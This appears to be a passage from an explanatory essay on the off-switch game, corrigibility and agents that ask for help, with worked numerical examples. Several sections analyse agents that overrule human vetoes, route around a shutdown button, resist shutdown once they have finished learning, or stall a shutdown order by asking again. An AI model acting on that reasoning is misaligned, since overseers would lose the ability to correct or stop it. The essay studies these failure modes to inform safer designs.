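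The example also assumes that each answer brings new evidence. If the person has misunderstood the proposal and would repeat the same mistake, the robot learns all it can from her first answer. It gains nothing by asking again, but would continue if it breaks ties in favour of asking. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a similar tie-breaking rule for an agent designed to be exactly indifferent to shutdown. Under that rule, the agent would defer whenever its actions could change the probability of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

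Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty to make it more cautious does strengthen its incentive to wait, but also lowers the value it produces for the person. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an agent is hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is under-confident.

The worked example could also be used to test language-model agents. A tester who sets the penalty for each question and the reliability of the answers knows the best rule for when to stop asking and act. The tester can then count separately how often an agent asks after it should have acted, acts too soon, or never decides.

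### When the person is wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should not defer to just anyone. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here U is the action's value, π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value, and π′ is the slope of π. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's choices respond strongly to the action's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

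Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and allow any pattern of human error. They treat a fallible person as one who sometimes acts as if her preferences were reversed. The value of waiting is then the expected gain from the good actions she allows minus the expected loss from the bad ones she allows. If she is right with probability r in either case, the example gives

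6r − 4(1 − r) = 10r − 4,

which exceeds the value of acting at once only if r is above 0.6. The kind of error matters too. If she stops every bad action but also vetoes 70 percent of the good ones, waiting is worth 1.8, and the robot does better to act.

A confident robot tolerates far less error. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value between −10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40. If Alice's answer were perfectly reliable, asking would be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

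40.5(1 − ε) − 0.5ε = 40.5 − 41ε,

which falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2 percent. People mishear, lie and deceive themselves about what they want, so an error rate of that size is hardly far-fetched.

Rob may still want to hear Alice's answer, as long as he can ignore it. With an error rate of 2 percent, he would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's theorem supports listening to Alice, but deferring to her also removes Rob's option of booking after she refuses. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that an agent is willing to listen when it can ignore the answer.

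Neth accepts that it is reasonable for Rob to overrule an answer that is probably mistaken if Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people from designers' mistakes about human preferences, and here that protection depends on the designer having given Rob good initial beliefs.

Neth also questions whether AI agents will always value information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free evidence because the evidence could be misleading. An agent that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly may also refuse it, and exact updating is too hard to compute in many realistic problems. Because such agents sometimes refuse information, they are less likely to keep asking endlessly, but they may also fail to ask when they should.

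### A wrong model of human values

Carey considers an agent that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows which it is and can advise the agent. There is a 10 percent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's model of what people value, so that the agent values the bad outcome at +54.

The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person advises. This causes a loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no case yields more than 2, the average is negative. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the agent expects to gain nothing from stopping.

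The outcome improves if the agent has a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders, because the person can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can find a route that avoids the button, it again loses 50. Carey concludes that designers should look for systems whose obedience depends on one small, verified component, rather than on an entire model of human values being correct.

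This also limits what an agent can achieve by asking more questions. A robot that accurately models a person's noisy answers eventually learns what the person wants, but Carey's faulty agent could keep hearing the person's advice and still draw the wrong conclusion about what to do.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

An agent that defers only in order to learn has no reason to defer once it finishes learning. *Fully updated deference*, an essay on this problem, argues that such an agent does best to observe people, work out its goal, and then pursue it without them. If the agent foresees this, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown before it finishes learning.

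In the worked example, the robot has reason to stop asking once "yes" leads by two, because it is then 96 percent sure that the action is good. If the person then says "no", it is still 86 percent sure, and acting is worth 7.14. Unless she can enforce her veto, her earlier answers also give the robot reason to overrule her.

A designer could try to make the uncertainty permanent by having the agent believe that human behaviour reveals nothing more about its goal. But then the agent would also have no reason to think that people's decisions serve the goal better than its own decisions do. The essay argues that it would maximise the average over the goals it still considers possible. If it were unsure whether to make paperclips or staples, it might fill half the universe with each.

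How serious this is depends on what the agent ends up believing. If it were sure to learn the right values, people would have much less need to correct it. A reply on the Alignment Forum argues that the problem is not a strong argument against giving agents uncertain goals. A comment on that reply counters that many researchers want corrigibility because they doubt anyone can write a learning procedure that eventually gets human values right. For them, uncertainty that ends when the agent finishes learning is not an adequate safeguard.

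An agent may also have reasons to defer that are unrelated to values. Clark points out that an override can correct mistakes in how an agent carries out its goal, as well as mistakes about what the goal should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a person may know a fact the robot doesn't. Because new facts keep appearing, this reason to defer can outlast the agent's uncertainty about what people want. It disappears if the agent comes to believe, rightly or wrongly, that it also knows the facts better than people do.

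### Asking for help ever more rarely

Some researchers have designed agents that provably ask for help less and less as they learn, without taking the risks of ordinary trial and error. These agents need help because an untried action might lead to permanent success or permanent disaster, and they can't safely find out which by trying it.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that considers many models of the world. It keeps just enough of the most probable ones to cover a set share of its belief, such as 95 percent, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. At each step, it also draws one model of the world and one model of its mentor at random, favoring those it thinks more probable. It lets the mentor choose the action if following the mentor looks better under the drawn models than its own plan does in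 the worst case, by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case estimate is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero. They can also make the agent pessimistic enough that it is very unlikely ever to be the first to cause any event in a chosen class. The proofs assume that the agent's set of models includes the true world and the true mentor, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. The calculations are intractable in general.

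An agent may keep asking questions forever even if its probability of asking goes to zero, just as Eve could keep slipping forever while her chance of a slip shrank. For example, an agent that asked with probability 1/t at step t, independently each time, would ask only about 14 questions in its first million steps but would never stop asking.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that an agent that rarely asks for help isn't safe in general. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex, any agent whose rate of asking goes to zero over time is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each needing its own answer. The agent has to guess in most of them, and the small risks add up, as Eve's did.

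An agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) combines that assumption with "local generalization", which means that what the mentor does in one situation works almost as well in a similar one. The paper's agent learns to predict the mentor, occasionally asking for help at random to improve its predictions. It also asks whenever its situation is too different from every recorded case in which the mentor chose the action it is considering.

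If n numbers can describe each situation, then over a run of T steps, both the number of questions and the reward lost relative to the mentor grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The share of steps with a question therefore shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring the same factors.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Run of a million steps | Run of a trillion steps |
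|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

The agent's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, also approaches zero as runs get longer, because the designer sets a stricter standard of familiarity for longer runs. But the table shows that an agent in a complicated environment could need help most of the time, for longer than anyone would supervise it. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that starting the agent with existing data could reduce the number of questions. Their method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which current systems lack.

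### Deferring to a person and deferring an act

In both of these designs, asking a question doesn't delay action, because the mentor chooses or demonstrates an action that happens at the same step. The robot with free questions, by contrast, postpones acting when it defers to a person. An agent can also postpone acting without consulting anyone, as the wine's owner does.

Real overseers take time to reply. Suppose the person in the original game always judges correctly, but each step of waiting reduces the payoff by 1. If she takes k steps to answer, asking is worth 6 − k, so it beats acting at once only if she replies in fewer than four steps. The benefit of asking also depends on the value of doing nothing, which is 0 in the game. If a patient is getting worse and inaction is worth −10, vetoing a bad treatment gains nothing because inaction is just as bad.

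Waiting is a safe default when little changes in the meantime and the agent can still act afterwards. An assistant that wants to delete old files can leave them alone overnight. Waiting is also worth a considerable loss when the action could cause permanent harm, as in Neth's example of an AI plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky orange forever. But waiting can itself be dangerous, as when a self-driving car stops in a fast lane to ask for directions. The car needs a safe fallback, such as pulling over, that it can carry out before anyone answers.

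A request for approval needs a time limit for the same reason that a shutdown order does. An agent told to "wait until someone replies" can follow that instruction forever if nobody does. The overseers should decide in advance what happens when the time runs out. If silence counts as permission, an agent that wants to act has a reason to ask when everyone is asleep, so silence should count as refusal for irreversible acts.

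An agent that responds to a person's shutdown order by asking "Are you sure?" and keeps running until it gets an answer is postponing the shutdown, so asking again is not a safe default in this case. If the agent doubts the order, it can record its doubts for its overseers as it stops.
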